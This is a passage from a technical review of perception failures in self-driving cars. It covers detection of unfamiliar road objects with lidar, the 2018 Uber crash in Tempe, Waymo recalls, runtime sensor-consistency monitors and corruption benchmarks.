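A sofa on a motorway is new to the detector if the training recordings contain no sofas. But the recording vehicle may have passed sofas left at the kerb for collection. If the annotators drew no boxes around them, the detector may have learned to ignore sofas, including one on a motorway. Drifting plastic bags probably appear in many recordings without a box. Ignoring them is usually right, since a car can drive through an empty bag, but ignoring a bag full of rubble is dangerous.

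The same object can therefore fall into different groups for different detectors. For example, the nuScenes annotators labelled debris, but a detector trained only on the ten test classes learns to treat it as background.

These differences affect both how to fix a detector and how to test it. Developers can add overturned lorries to the training data and draw boxes around kerbside sofas, but they can't collect examples of an object nobody has thought of. CODA, a dataset from 2022, contains 1,500 scenes with unusual objects, taken from the driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE. Nekrasov and colleagues argue that some of these objects, such as traffic cones and barriers, may also appear in the training data, so a good score doesn't necessarily mean that a detector can handle something new.

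STU uses test objects chosen because they appeared neither among the unlabelled objects in its training recordings nor among the debris in nuScenes. It also excludes parking meters, utility boxes and lamps from the scoring, because these appeared without labels in the networks' training data.

### The argument that lidar registers anything solid

The claim that a car with lidar can avoid any solid object without knowing what it is depends on four premises, and each can fail. Some people make this claim because an object such as a sofa produces lidar points whether or not the detector has a label for it.

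The object has to return light. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAD*, a benchmark for unusual road objects, point out that lidar alone cannot detect cables or nails close to the road surface. A chain across an entrance can be nearly as difficult. At 20 metres, neighbouring beams of the nuScenes lidar are 45 centimetres apart. A taut, level chain 2 centimetres thick would lie between two beams in most scans. (A sagging chain has a better chance of crossing a beam, as does any chain scanned by a lidar with more beams.)

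The software then has to separate the object from the ground, usually by removing the road points first so that whatever stands on the road forms its own cluster. If it removes everything less than 20 centimetres above the estimated road surface, it also removes a plank 10 centimetres high. A 5-centimetre limit keeps the plank but tolerates much less error in the estimated slope. An error of half a degree shifts the estimated surface by 35 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres, enough for the software to mistake bare road for an obstacle. Nekrasov and colleagues report that ground-removal methods depend heavily on such settings and miss many smaller objects.

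Next, the trained network must not discard the object. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an armchair standing on a road. A network trained to give every lidar point one of its known labels called the armchair "road", which removed the obstacle even though the lidar had recorded it correctly.

Finally, the planner has to treat an object as an obstacle even when the detector can't identify it. In 2018, the software in Uber's test cars did this only partly. It assumed that any object labelled "other" would stay still, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

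The argument is strongest for a large, nearby object on a flat road, which returns hundreds of points well above the surface. Even then, it shows only that the data contain the obstacle.

### The Uber crash of March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its driving system reported no sensor failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software classified her. Times are in seconds before the impact.

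| Time | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
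| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

(The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency, but only for a planned turn at the next junction.)

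The woman pushing a bicycle was an unusual example of a known class, and the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The changing labels also caused the software to mispredict the pedestrian's movement. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so it predicted that she would stand still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record several new positions, it assigned her the goal of travelling along the next lane. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved more than 7 metres sideways in the 5.2 seconds after the lidar first detected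 her.

Even a wrong label might have been enough if the software had kept her earlier positions, since these would have shown her moving towards the car's lane. It also had room to stop. The system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed that braking to build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, she was about 48 metres away. (This calculation leaves out delays in the computer and the brakes.)

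By the time the software recognised an emergency, braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. It then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Even after that second, it was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only make the collision less severe. The car hit her at 63 km/h. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

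The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors, and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when braking can't prevent a collision. Uber told investigators it estimated that the new software would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

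### Waymo's recall after collisions with chains and gates

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless vehicles because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions seven collisions that NHTSA had asked about and nine more that Waymo reported during the inquiry. The collisions took place between December 2022 and December 2024 and injured nobody. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* also gives a total of 16.

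Waymo had installed the corrected software on every affected vehicle by 26 December 2024, so the recall required no further repair. The company says the update made such collisions significantly less likely but gives no rate.

The recall report attributes the collisions to how the system detected the objects or how it responded to them, but does not separate the two kinds of case. A thin chain might return too few points. A closed gate should return plenty, but the software could misclassify it as part of a roadside fence, or the planner could predict that it would open. The collisions show that vehicles with several lidars, radars and cameras still hit solid barriers, but not whether the sensing, classification or planning failed.

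Some hazards are not solid objects. A flooded road has no obstacle to steer around, so the planning software has to determine whether the road is passable. In April 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads*. Waymo restricted driving in severe weather and issued an interim update, but was still working on a full remedy at the time of the recall.

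### Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

Out-of-distribution detection gives each object, or each lidar point, a score for how unlike the training data it is. The simplest methods use the raw class scores f₁ to f_K that the network already computes. One treats a low maximum score as a sign of unfamiliarity. Another calculates the entropy of the class probabilities p_k, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. A third uses an "energy" that rises when all the raw scores are low:

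entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

energy = −log Σ exp(f_k)

The table applies them to three invented objects. A higher entropy or energy means that the object is less familiar.

| Object | Raw scores for car, pedestrian, barrier | Highest score | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 8, 1, 0 | 8 | 0.01 | −8.0 |
| Sofa that resembles no class | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.98 | −2.6 |
| Sofa that resembles a car | 7, 1, 0 | 7 | 0.02 | −7.0 |

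All three methods can pick out the first sofa, but they can barely distinguish the second from an ordinary car. They rely on the network's uncertainty, which is missing when the network is overconfident. Nekrasov and colleagues observed this when a network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty.

Developers can instead train the network to react to unfamiliar shapes. Since nobody has examples of every possible object, they make artificial ones. An earlier method rescales known objects at random, for instance by shrinking a car. Li and colleagues alter the road surface in recorded scans:

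1. Their software picks a random patch of road in the point cloud.
2. It computes a smooth random pattern over the patch, of the kind that graphics programs use for natural textures.
3. It raises the points where the pattern is strongest, by up to a set height.
4. It labels the largest connected group of raised points as unfamiliar.

Their network has K extra outputs for unfamiliar shapes alongside the K class scores. Its unfamiliarity score is

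S = W × log(Σ_all exp(f) / Σ_known exp(f))

where the upper sum runs over all 2K outputs and the lower one over the known classes. If the sofa that resembles a car also gets 9 on one of the extra outputs, the logarithm is about 2.1. For an ordinary car with 1 on that output, it is about 0.001. The weight W is never less than 1. A small part of the network computes it by comparing the class scores with the patterns typical of each class in training. This is meant to correct for the huge imbalance between common classes such as road and rare ones such as bicycle.

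Li and colleagues also tried using the unlabelled objects in the recordings as examples of unfamiliar objects. The next table gives the point-level AP on the STU validation scenes.

| Training examples of unfamiliar objects | AP |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled objects only | 2.1 |
| Unlabelled and artificial objects, treated alike | 11.0 |
| Artificial objects only | 67.1 |
| Both, with unlabelled objects as less certain examples | 74.2 |
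| Same, without the weight W | 58.7 |

Many of the unlabelled objects were bins, parking meters and lamps. Li and colleagues think the network learned to recognise those instead of learning what unfamiliar objects have in common. This is fairly direct evidence that background objects from the training data are a poor substitute for new kinds of object.

The artificial objects and most of the real objects in STU are bumps rising from the road, so the high score may not carry over to a chain stretched across a road or a cable hanging above it.

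### Comparing objects with words

Open-vocabulary detection replaces the fixed list of classes with text. It relies on language-image models such as CLIP, which train on pairs of pictures and captions until a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. If v is the list for an image region and t the list for a phrase, their similarity is

cos(v, t) = v · t / (|v| |t|)

A developer can add "sofa" to the vocabulary of some detectors by typing the word, without drawing boxes around sofas in training images, but someone still has to think of the word. Xia and colleagues tested such detectors with the common classes of five driving datasets and two catch-all phrases, "object that affects traffic" and "others". Open-ended models instead generate a name for each region themselves.

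These models work on flat images, but a car also needs to know how far away each object is. Xia and colleagues add a small network that estimates depth inside each 2D box, optionally corrects the estimate with lidar points, and converts the result into a 3D box.

The benchmark contains 2,000 scenes from the five datasets. Its labels cover 13,164 common objects and 6,597 unusual ones that the original annotators had left out. They span 206 classes, compared with 34 in CODA. A 3D detection must match a labeled object in both location and the meaning of its name. The score is an average over 12 combinations of the four nuScenes distance limits and three levels of similarity between the predicted and correct names, so a detector loses little for calling a sofa a "couch".

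Xia and colleagues found that open-vocabulary and open-ended models handled unusual objects and new places better than specialised detectors but did worse on common objects such as cars. So they merged the output of both types and removed duplicates, which they identified as boxes that overlapped and had similar names. This keeps the specialised detector's accuracy on ordinary traffic but lets through false detections from either model.

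The labelling process roughly shows how well the models of 2024 could name unusual objects. When the software marked objects with boxes, the best of three models named about 90% of them correctly, and people checked the results. Open manholes and fallen wires remained difficult. A detector in a car has a harder task because it has to find the object as well as name it.

Text can also help a lidar detector recognise what it does not know. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, leave CenterPoint unchanged and add a small network that converts its features for each object into CLIP's text features. During training, the features of a pedestrian move towards those of the sentence "This object is a pedestrian." In use, the software compares each detected object with one such sentence per known class. If even the best match is weak, it flags the object as unfamiliar. (It also multiplies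 the similarity by the length of the feature list, because similarity alone did not separate the two groups well enough.)

The tests used nine kinds of object that the nuScenes detection task leaves out, and every scene containing them was removed from the training data. With one version of CenterPoint, the earlier method of rescaling known objects produced fewer errors than the text method at the usual threshold, probably because many of the unfamiliar objects in nuScenes are small. With the other version, the text method performed much better. Both methods can only score boxes that CenterPoint has already produced, so neither helps if it outputs no box for an object such as a deer.

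### Occupancy maps without classes

An occupancy map leaves out names altogether. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates how likely each is to contain something solid. A laser return from inside a cube is evidence that it is occupied, and a pulse that passes through is evidence that it is empty. The traditional method adds up this evidence in logarithmic form:

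L_new = L_old + log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of occupancy that one measurement suggests, and L starts at 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%.

Suppose that a return counts as p = 0.7 and a pulse passing through as p = 0.4. Three returns from a sofa raise the probability for a cube to 93%, with no need for the word "sofa". A chain is different because it fills only a small part of each cube. If one pulse hits it and nine pass through the same cube, the probability falls to 6% and the chain disappears from the map. Engineers could make a single return outweigh any number of passing pulses, but then every snowflake would leave an occupied cube behind. (The two values of p are invented, and nothing in Waymo's recall report suggests that its cars hit chains for this reason.)

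Developers can also train a network to predict from camera images which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. Such a network does not need a list of object classes, but it still depends on its training data, so it can misjudge shapes or surfaces unlike those in that data.

Even a perfect occupancy map doesn't identify the objects in it. A drifting bag and a concrete block of the same size occupy the same cubes, and so do a statue and a person about to step off the kerb. Most planners would therefore need a trained detector as well as the map.

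### Disagreement between geometry and training

A car can run both kinds of detector and look for objects that only one of them reports:

1. A geometric detector removes the ground from the point cloud and groups the remaining points that lie close together.
2. A trained detector processes the same scan and outputs its boxes.
3. The software matches the groups to the boxes by position.
4. It treats a group without a box as a possible unfamiliar object and passes it to the planner.

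This check would catch the armchair that a trained network labelled "road", as long as the first step does not remove the chair's points along with the ground. It would also catch an overturned lorry that the trained detector missed. It would not flag the chair labelled "other vehicle" if that label came with a box in the right place, because both detectors would report an object there.

The difficulty is that many of these groups of points are harmless. Bushes, walls, signposts and clouds of exhaust all return points, but the detector draws no box around them. Software can discard groups that lie outside the road or match a stored map, but a map can show the edge of the road in the wrong place, as it did in the Cruise collision.

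An ensemble of trained networks provides no such geometric check. The ensemble of three that Nekrasov and colleagues tested raised fewer false alarms than their other methods but still missed most objects. They did not test geometric methods or methods that use an occupancy map, so their results do not show how well either would do on the same roads.

### Results on STU

The STU dataset has 70 sequences with unfamiliar objects, recorded with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Two show objects that the team came across on public roads. For the other 68, the team placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on quiet roads. The test set contains 51 of the 70 sequences, and its labels are not public.

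The table combines test-set results from Nekrasov and colleagues and from Li and colleagues. AP and the false-alarm rate are measured on single points. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary points a method flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. An object counts as found if the flagged group of points and the true group overlap by at least half. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

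| Method | AP | False-alarm rate | Objects found | Reported objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | 1.0 | 81.5% | 26.1% | 1% |
| Trained on unlabelled objects | 3.9 | 78.6% | 17.6% | 5% |
| Three networks combined | 5.2 | 58.1% | 16.8% | 8% |
| Artificial objects, weighted energy | 53.8 | 3.7% | 20.3% | 40% |
| Artificial objects, extra outputs | 61.3 | 3.3% | 25.6% | 40% |

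The 2026 method in the last row has an AP nearly 12 times that of the best 2025 method in the table, but it finds no more objects than the simplest method. The improvement comes from fewer false alarms. The simplest method reports roughly 89 nonexistent objects for every real one, while the 2026 method reports 1.5.

Finding a quarter of the objects may not be as bad as it sounds, because the test can count a chair as missed when the software flags only its back, even though the planner would still have something to avoid. But the test also leaves out distant debris and the thinnest chains, because it includes only objects within 50 metres that have at least five lidar points.

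Performance also depends on which objects a test contains. The same method found 50.5% of objects in the validation scenes, twice the share it found in the test scenes. The comparison omits an earlier method by most of the same researchers, from *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), so the twelvefold improvement is only over the original STU methods.

Methods score higher on tests that reuse leftover classes from ordinary datasets. Li and colleagues treated two miscellaneous classes as unfamiliar in SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every lidar point. The highest-class-score method reached 53.9 AP there, compared with 1.0 on STU. Those classes have little variety, and they may also make up a larger share of the points, which by itself raises AP.

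Test objects can also be computer models inserted into real scans. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) does this for three driving datasets, placing objects within 50 metres of the lidar and adjusting their points to match its scanning pattern. This avoids having to place real objects, such as furniture, on a road, but Nekrasov and colleagues caution that artificial scenes often have unrealistic sensor data or object sizes.

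### The cost of false alarms

An STU scan has around 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to unfamiliar objects. If 40 do, a method that detects 95% of them with a false-alarm rate of 3.3% would flag 38 points correctly and about 3,300 wrongly, so only one flagged point in 88 would belong to an unfamiliar object. The best of the 2025 methods, which combines three networks, would wrongly flag about 58,000 points.

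Grouping the points into objects removes many isolated errors. But nearly every STU sequence contains an unfamiliar object, and such objects are much rarer in ordinary driving. Suppose a car encounters one real hazard every ten hours and its software reports one nonexistent object in every 1,000 scans. At ten scans a second, that is 36 false alarms an hour, or 360 for each real hazard. To average one false alarm an hour, the software could report a nonexistent object in only one of every 36,000 scans.

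Methods that score whole objects have the same problem. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of known objects pass as familiar. On a street with 30 cars and pedestrians, the software would then flag one or two of them as unfamiliar per scan.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the car responds. Slowing from 50 to 45 km/h for a plastic bag is a minor nuisance, while an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. A planner could therefore slow the car when the unfamiliarity score passes a low threshold and brake hard only when it passes a high one.

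The software could also ignore unfamiliar objects outside the car's lane, where most bushes and signposts are, but to do this safely it has to track them and predict their movement before they reach the lane. Uber's software applied almost the same rule to objects it labelled "other", and the pedestrian in Tempe was outside the lane until about 1.5 seconds before the car hit her.

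## Noticing a perception failure while the system runs

A runtime monitor is software that checks, during driving, whether the perception system's output is still good enough to act on. It first detects that something is wrong, then identifies which sensor or software module is at fault. The vehicle then responds by giving one sensor less weight, slowing down, stopping, or handing control to a person.

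A system with a robust fusion network still needs a monitor. Possenti and colleagues point out that when fusion compensates for a degraded sensor, it hides the degradation without identifying the sensor. A car with a failing lidar could drive for weeks by relying on its cameras, then miss objects the first time it takes an unlit road at night.

### A camera at 40 metres and a lidar at 30

The simplest monitor compares two measurements of the same object. Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead in fog. The camera detector places it at 40 metres, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 4 metres. The lidar picks up echoes from a dense patch of fog and places the car at 30 metres, still with its clear-air standard deviation of 0.1 metres.

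Fusion software often weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, the square of the standard deviation:

x = (40/4² + 30/0.1²) / (1/4² + 1/0.1²) = 30.006 metres

The camera has almost no influence. The fused distance is 10 metres wrong, yet it comes with a stated error of 10 centimetres.

A consistency check divides the squared difference between the measurements by the sum of their variances:

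d² = (40 − 30)² / (4² + 0.1²) = 6.25

If the stated errors are right, independent and normally distributed, d² exceeds 3.84 in 5% of comparisons and 6.63 in 1%. A d² of 6.25 therefore raises an alarm at the 95% threshold but not at the 99% threshold. The camera's imprecision limits the check. Even if the camera's estimate were exactly right, the lidar could be wrong by up to 10.3 metres without raising an alarm at the 99% threshold. Averaging five frames would raise d² to about 31 if the camera's errors were independent from frame to frame, but a network that misjudges the distance of an unusual car in one frame will probably do so again a tenth of a second later.

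The alarm does not show which sensor is wrong, because d² would be the same if the lidar were right and the camera were off by 10 metres. If the camera were also wrong and put the car at 31 metres, d² would be 0.06, and the monitor would accept both wrong measurements because they agree.

### Three sensors and a wrong majority

When two sensors disagree, comparing each with a radar can show which one is wrong. The table shows the results of comparing each pair of sensors, assuming that a comparison fails whenever exactly one of the two is wrong.

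| What is wrong | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pass | pass | pass |
| Camera | fail | fail | pass |
| Lidar | fail | pass | fail |
| Radar | pass | fail | fail |
| Camera and lidar, with the same error | pass | fail | fail |
| All three, with the same error | pass | pass | pass |

When a single sensor fails, the pattern of disagreement among the sensors shows which one it is. But if fog causes the same error in the camera and the lidar, the pattern matches that of a faulty radar, and a majority vote identifies the radar as faulty even though it is the only sensor working correctly.

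Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed a general theory of which failures such patterns can identify, building on a 1967 model for finding faulty processors in multi-processor computers. They call a system κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every failure correctly, provided that no more than κ failures are present. For pairwise comparisons like those in the table, they give conditions that together guarantee this. Two of them are

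κ ≤ (N − 1)/2 and κ ≤ the smallest number of tests that cover any one failure

where N is the number of possible failures. The third requires the tests to connect the components densely enough. With one possible failure per sensor, two sensors give κ = 0 and three give κ = 1. Guaranteeing the identification of two simultaneous failures takes at least five sensors.

The guarantee also depends on how good the tests are. Antonante and colleagues applied the theory to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They monitored its camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that fuses their outputs, and listed 16 possible failures. Each of the four modules can fail, and each module's output can contain three kinds of error, which are a missed or nonexistent object, a wrong position, and a wrong class. They compared every pair of outputs using one test for each kind of error, which makes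 18 tests.

| Assumption about the tests | Failures that the tests are guaranteed to identify |
|---|---|
| A test fails whenever anything it covers is wrong | up to 5 |
| Same, but it may pass if everything it covers is wrong | up to 3 |
| It passes when all is well, and may do either otherwise | 0 |

These numbers count a faulty module and its faulty output as separate failures, so a lidar detector that puts one car in the wrong place counts as two. Two faulty detectors make at least four failures, so the guarantee in the second row covers only one faulty detector at a time. The tests in the last row, which Antonante and colleagues describe as the easiest to build, come with no guarantee.

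### Identifying failures in Apollo

Without a guarantee, a monitor can still look for the most probable explanation. If a lidar is wrong 4% of the time and a camera 1%, and they disagree, the lidar is wrong in about 80% of cases. Antonante and colleagues extend this calculation to all 16 failures with a factor graph, a network of linked probabilities. They use recordings to estimate how often each failure occurs and how often each test misses a failure or raises a false alarm.

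They tried it in a driving simulator, in ten scenarios that included an overturned lorry, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys, at different times of day and in rain and fog. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds. Two outputs failed the position test if their positions for an object differed by at least 2.5 metres. The test for missed objects compared only the number of objects, so a detector that missed a pedestrian and reported a nonexistent one elsewhere would have passed it, though it would probably have failed the position test.

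The table gives accuracy in per cent. For detection, the monitor has to decide only whether anything is wrong.

| Method | Identification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Blame everything that a failed test covers | 84.85 | 89.09 |
| Blame the less trusted of the two modules | 92.39 | 89.09 |
| Find the fewest failures that explain the results | 91.06 | 89.09 |
| Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 92.84 | 76.67 |
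| Factor graph | 93.30 | 76.67 |

(The paper's text gives 96.72% as the factor graph's overall accuracy, but its results table lists that figure for outputs alone.)

The factor graph identifies failures best, but it beats a fixed ranking of trust by only 24 judgements out of 2,640. It is worse at detecting failures than a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever a test fails, because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. A monitor could use the simple rule to detect failures and the factor graph to identify them. Accuracy also overstates how well all the methods perform, since most of the 16 failures are absent at any moment. The factor graph's precision was 85% and its recall was 67%, so it missed a third of the failures.

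The fixed ranking put the radar first, then the fused output, the lidar and the camera. That order worked well in these scenarios, but in the foggy example above it would wrongly identify the camera as the faulty source. Learned probabilities have a similar weakness. Antonante and colleagues derive an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes, but it holds only if future failures follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. A distribution shift can break that condition just when the vehicle most needs the monitor.

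### A deer that leaves the radar's view

In another scenario, which Antonante and colleagues kept out of the training data, a deer crosses the road ahead of the car. The radar detects it and the camera does not, so their outputs disagree and the monitor correctly reports that the camera has missed an object. The first alarm comes 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car is travelling at 8.43 metres per second (30 km/h) and needs 1.4 seconds to stop.

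A little later the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. The lidar detector misses it too, so the camera and lidar outputs both show a clear road, and because they match, the alarm stops until the radar detects the deer again. To fix this, Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test treat an object as still present after it leaves one sensor's view.

Much of the margin comes from the car's low speed. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 60 metres in 7.19 seconds. With the same braking, a car at 108 km/h would need 75 metres to stop, which is more than that distance. The monitor raised no false alarms in ten runs of this scenario, but ten short simulated runs are not enough to estimate how often it would raise them in months of ordinary traffic. A planner that follows the "either" rule would also have stopped for this deer without a monitor, but with more false alarms.

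### Uncertainty maps as alarms

All these tests need two outputs to compare. The fusion network of Tao and colleagues instead provides a separate signal for each sensor by predicting how badly each part of its camera and lidar data is damaged. They measured how far the predicted uncertainty rose above its normal level for 13 faults in the CARLA simulator, eight of which are shown in the table. Severity is the average damage over the whole image or lidar map, where 100% means total destruction.

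| Fault | Severity | Uncertainty relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: signal lost | 100% | 37.5 times |
| Camera: motion blur | 91% | 29.1 times |
| Camera: low light | 60% | 7.1 times |
| Camera: ghost images | 31% | 3.6 times |
| Camera: colour shift | 11% | 1.1 times |
| Lidar: signal lost | 100% | 57.9 times |
| Lidar: one sector blocked | 64% | 37.7 times |
| Lidar: dust-like speckle | 18% | 3.2 times |

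Twelve of the 13 faults at least tripled the uncertainty. The exception is the colour shift, such as a wrong white balance, which would be nearly impossible to tell from normal variation. Tao and colleagues think their image network is insensitive to it. The training may also contribute, because the network learns to multiply its uncertainty by e^(3M), where M is the damage, and 11% damage gives a factor of only 1.4. The researchers have not yet tested whether colour shifts harm the driving, and the weak response does no harm if they don't.

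A strong warning signal does not guarantee that the network will rely much less on a damaged sensor. As lidar damage rises from zero to 90%, the network cuts its average weight on lidar features from 0.25 to 0.01. For the same damage to the camera, the weight on camera features falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. When both sensors are damaged, the weight on the camera rises. The network divides its reliance between the two sensors in shares that add up to 1, so a large drop in the lidar's share raises the camera's share even if the camera is damaged too.

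The network has a separate output that estimates uncertainty for the planned path as a whole, taking into account the worst-affected part of each sensor's data. Tao and colleagues propose using it as a warning signal for a safety controller. They report no false-alarm rate, so its value as an alarm is unknown.

Tao and colleagues' method also stops working when a sensor fails completely, because the uncertainty is then high everywhere and the network can no longer pick out the reliable parts of the data. They recommend combining the method with an external signal of sensor health or a fallback. A check for missing data would detect a dead lidar, but not a jammed one that keeps returning false points.

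### Alarms for unfamiliar conditions

Out-of-distribution detection can also judge a whole camera image or lidar scan instead of a single object. A basic version computes a few numbers x_i for each frame, such as brightness and contrast, and measures how far they lie from the training averages μ_i in units of the usual spread σ_i:

D² = Σ ((x_i − μ_i)/σ_i)²

If brightness averaged 110 in training with a standard deviation of 20, a night image with a brightness of 30 adds 16 to D². A sofa on the road might lower the brightness from 110 to 109, which adds only 0.0025. An alarm on the whole input can therefore detect nightfall or fog, but finding a single unfamiliar object requires the object-level methods. More elaborate versions of the alarm use a network's learned features instead of brightness. Antonante and colleagues note that their framework could include such an alarm as another test.

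Hodge and colleagues see out-of-distribution detection as a way to notice that a vehicle has left its operational design domain. This works only when leaving the domain changes the sensor data. A street just outside the permitted area may look exactly like those in the training recordings, in which case the car's departure from the domain can be detected only from its position on a map. Conversely, a night image may be far from the training data even though night driving is within the domain. The alarm is still useful then because it points to a gap in the training data, but the object detector may be working well.

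### Few false alarms per frame, many per day

False alarms add up for a monitor, as they do for a detector of unfamiliar objects. At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one healthy frame in 10,000 could stop the car about every 17 minutes. If a real failure occurs once in 100 hours and the monitor always catches it, there are about 360 false alarms for each real one.

False alarms are harder to avoid in the consistency check because it runs separately for every object. With 20 objects in view, it makes 200 comparisons a second. Chance alone would produce ten false alarms a second at the 95% threshold and two at the 99% threshold. To limit them to one an hour, engineers would have to raise the threshold for d² from 6.63 to about 23. The check would then trigger an alarm only when the camera and lidar disagreed by more than 19 metres, so it would miss the 10-metre error in the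 fog.

Requiring three flagged frames in a row delays each stop by a fifth of a second, and it prevents fewer false stops than it would if false alarms were independent, because false alarms cluster. At a rate of one in 10,000 frames, independent false alarms would occur three in a row about once in 28 million hours. If a tenth of the wrongly flagged frames instead come in runs of ten, for instance when the car passes under a bridge, the car still stops wrongly about once every 28 hours.

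A more flexible approach estimates the camera's condition from a series of frames. In *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention*, Roy, Aggarwal and Yin (2026) measure blur, lighting and blocked areas in each image. A hidden Markov model uses these measurements to update, frame by frame, the probability that the camera is normal, degrading, faulty or recovering. This raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faulty frames and the accuracy on healthy frames) by 3 to 8 points compared with judging each frame separately.

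In a test with artificial faults, the estimate lagged three to six frames behind the fault. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 6 to 12 metres in that time. Smoothing also made the system change detectors less often in fog, at night and with a dirty lens, but more often in rain, because the model made brief flickers from droplets look like a lasting fault. Roy and colleagues conclude that the amount of smoothing should match how long each kind of fault lasts.

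### Reweighting, slowing, stopping and handing over

Antonante and colleagues leave the response to an alert for future work, while Hodge and colleagues advise developers to decide on it before deployment. A developer should specify the immediate action for each alert, how to assess its effect and how to correct the underlying problem. Some actions require more information from the monitor than others.

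Reweighting works only if the monitor correctly identifies the faulty sensor. In the example of the car in fog, suppose the monitor identifies the lidar as faulty and raises its standard deviation from 0.1 to 5 metres. The fused distance becomes 36.1 metres with a standard deviation of 3.1, which is consistent with the true distance of 40. If the monitor instead identifies the camera as faulty and doubles its standard deviation to 8 metres, d² falls to 1.6 and the alarm stops, even though the fused distance is still 30 metres, 10 metres too short.

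The system can slow the vehicle once it detects a failure, even without knowing which sensor is wrong, because the planner can act on the more cautious measurement. Suppose the car ahead is stationary, and braking takes effect after half a second and then slows the vehicle by 6 metres per second every second. The vehicle can stop within 30 metres from 58 km/h and within 40 metres from 69 km/h, so 58 km/h is safe whichever sensor is right. The method fails if both sensors miss the car or place it too far away. Roy and colleagues use a different mild response: a router that switches to a faster but less accurate detector when a camera fault suggests that the computer will soon be overloaded. The router missed fewer deadlines in tests that imposed this link between faults and overload, but they found no such link in eight real recordings made in bad weather.

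Stopping is the strongest response a driverless car can make by itself, but it is dangerous in a motorway lane. To reach the hard shoulder, a car without a separate backup has to rely on the perception system that its monitor has just flagged as doubtful. Pulling over can be dangerous too, as when a Cruise car in San Francisco stopped and then drove towards the roadside with a pedestrian underneath it.

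Handing over control works only if a person is ready and has enough time. A driver who needs four seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake travels 80 metres at 72 km/h, twice the distance to the car in the fog. The form of the warning matters too. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's visibility warnings also covers a 2024 change that turned the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技, citing Electrek.

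## Tests that search for failures before deployment

Besides monitoring for failures on the road, developers try to provoke them before deployment by damaging recorded sensor data, adding objects to recordings, simulating faults in a virtual car or driving a real car on a closed track. In tests on recordings, a failure is a wrong detection. In simulated and real drives, it can be a collision or a broken traffic rule, though many wrong detections cause neither.

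### Corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks such as KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and MultiCorrupt score a detector on labelled recordings before and after software has damaged the data. Because the scenes stay the same, any drop in the score comes from the damage. Dong and colleagues point out that real recordings of bad weather come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data, so a low score on them could have several causes.

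A benchmark that adds simulated corruption to recorded sensor data can only reveal failures under the types of corruption and in the scenes it includes. Most such benchmarks apply one type of corruption at a time, whereas a real car can encounter an unusual object in a snowstorm. The recorded drive also doesn't change in response to the detector's output, so if the detector misses a cyclist, the car still follows the path its human driver took.

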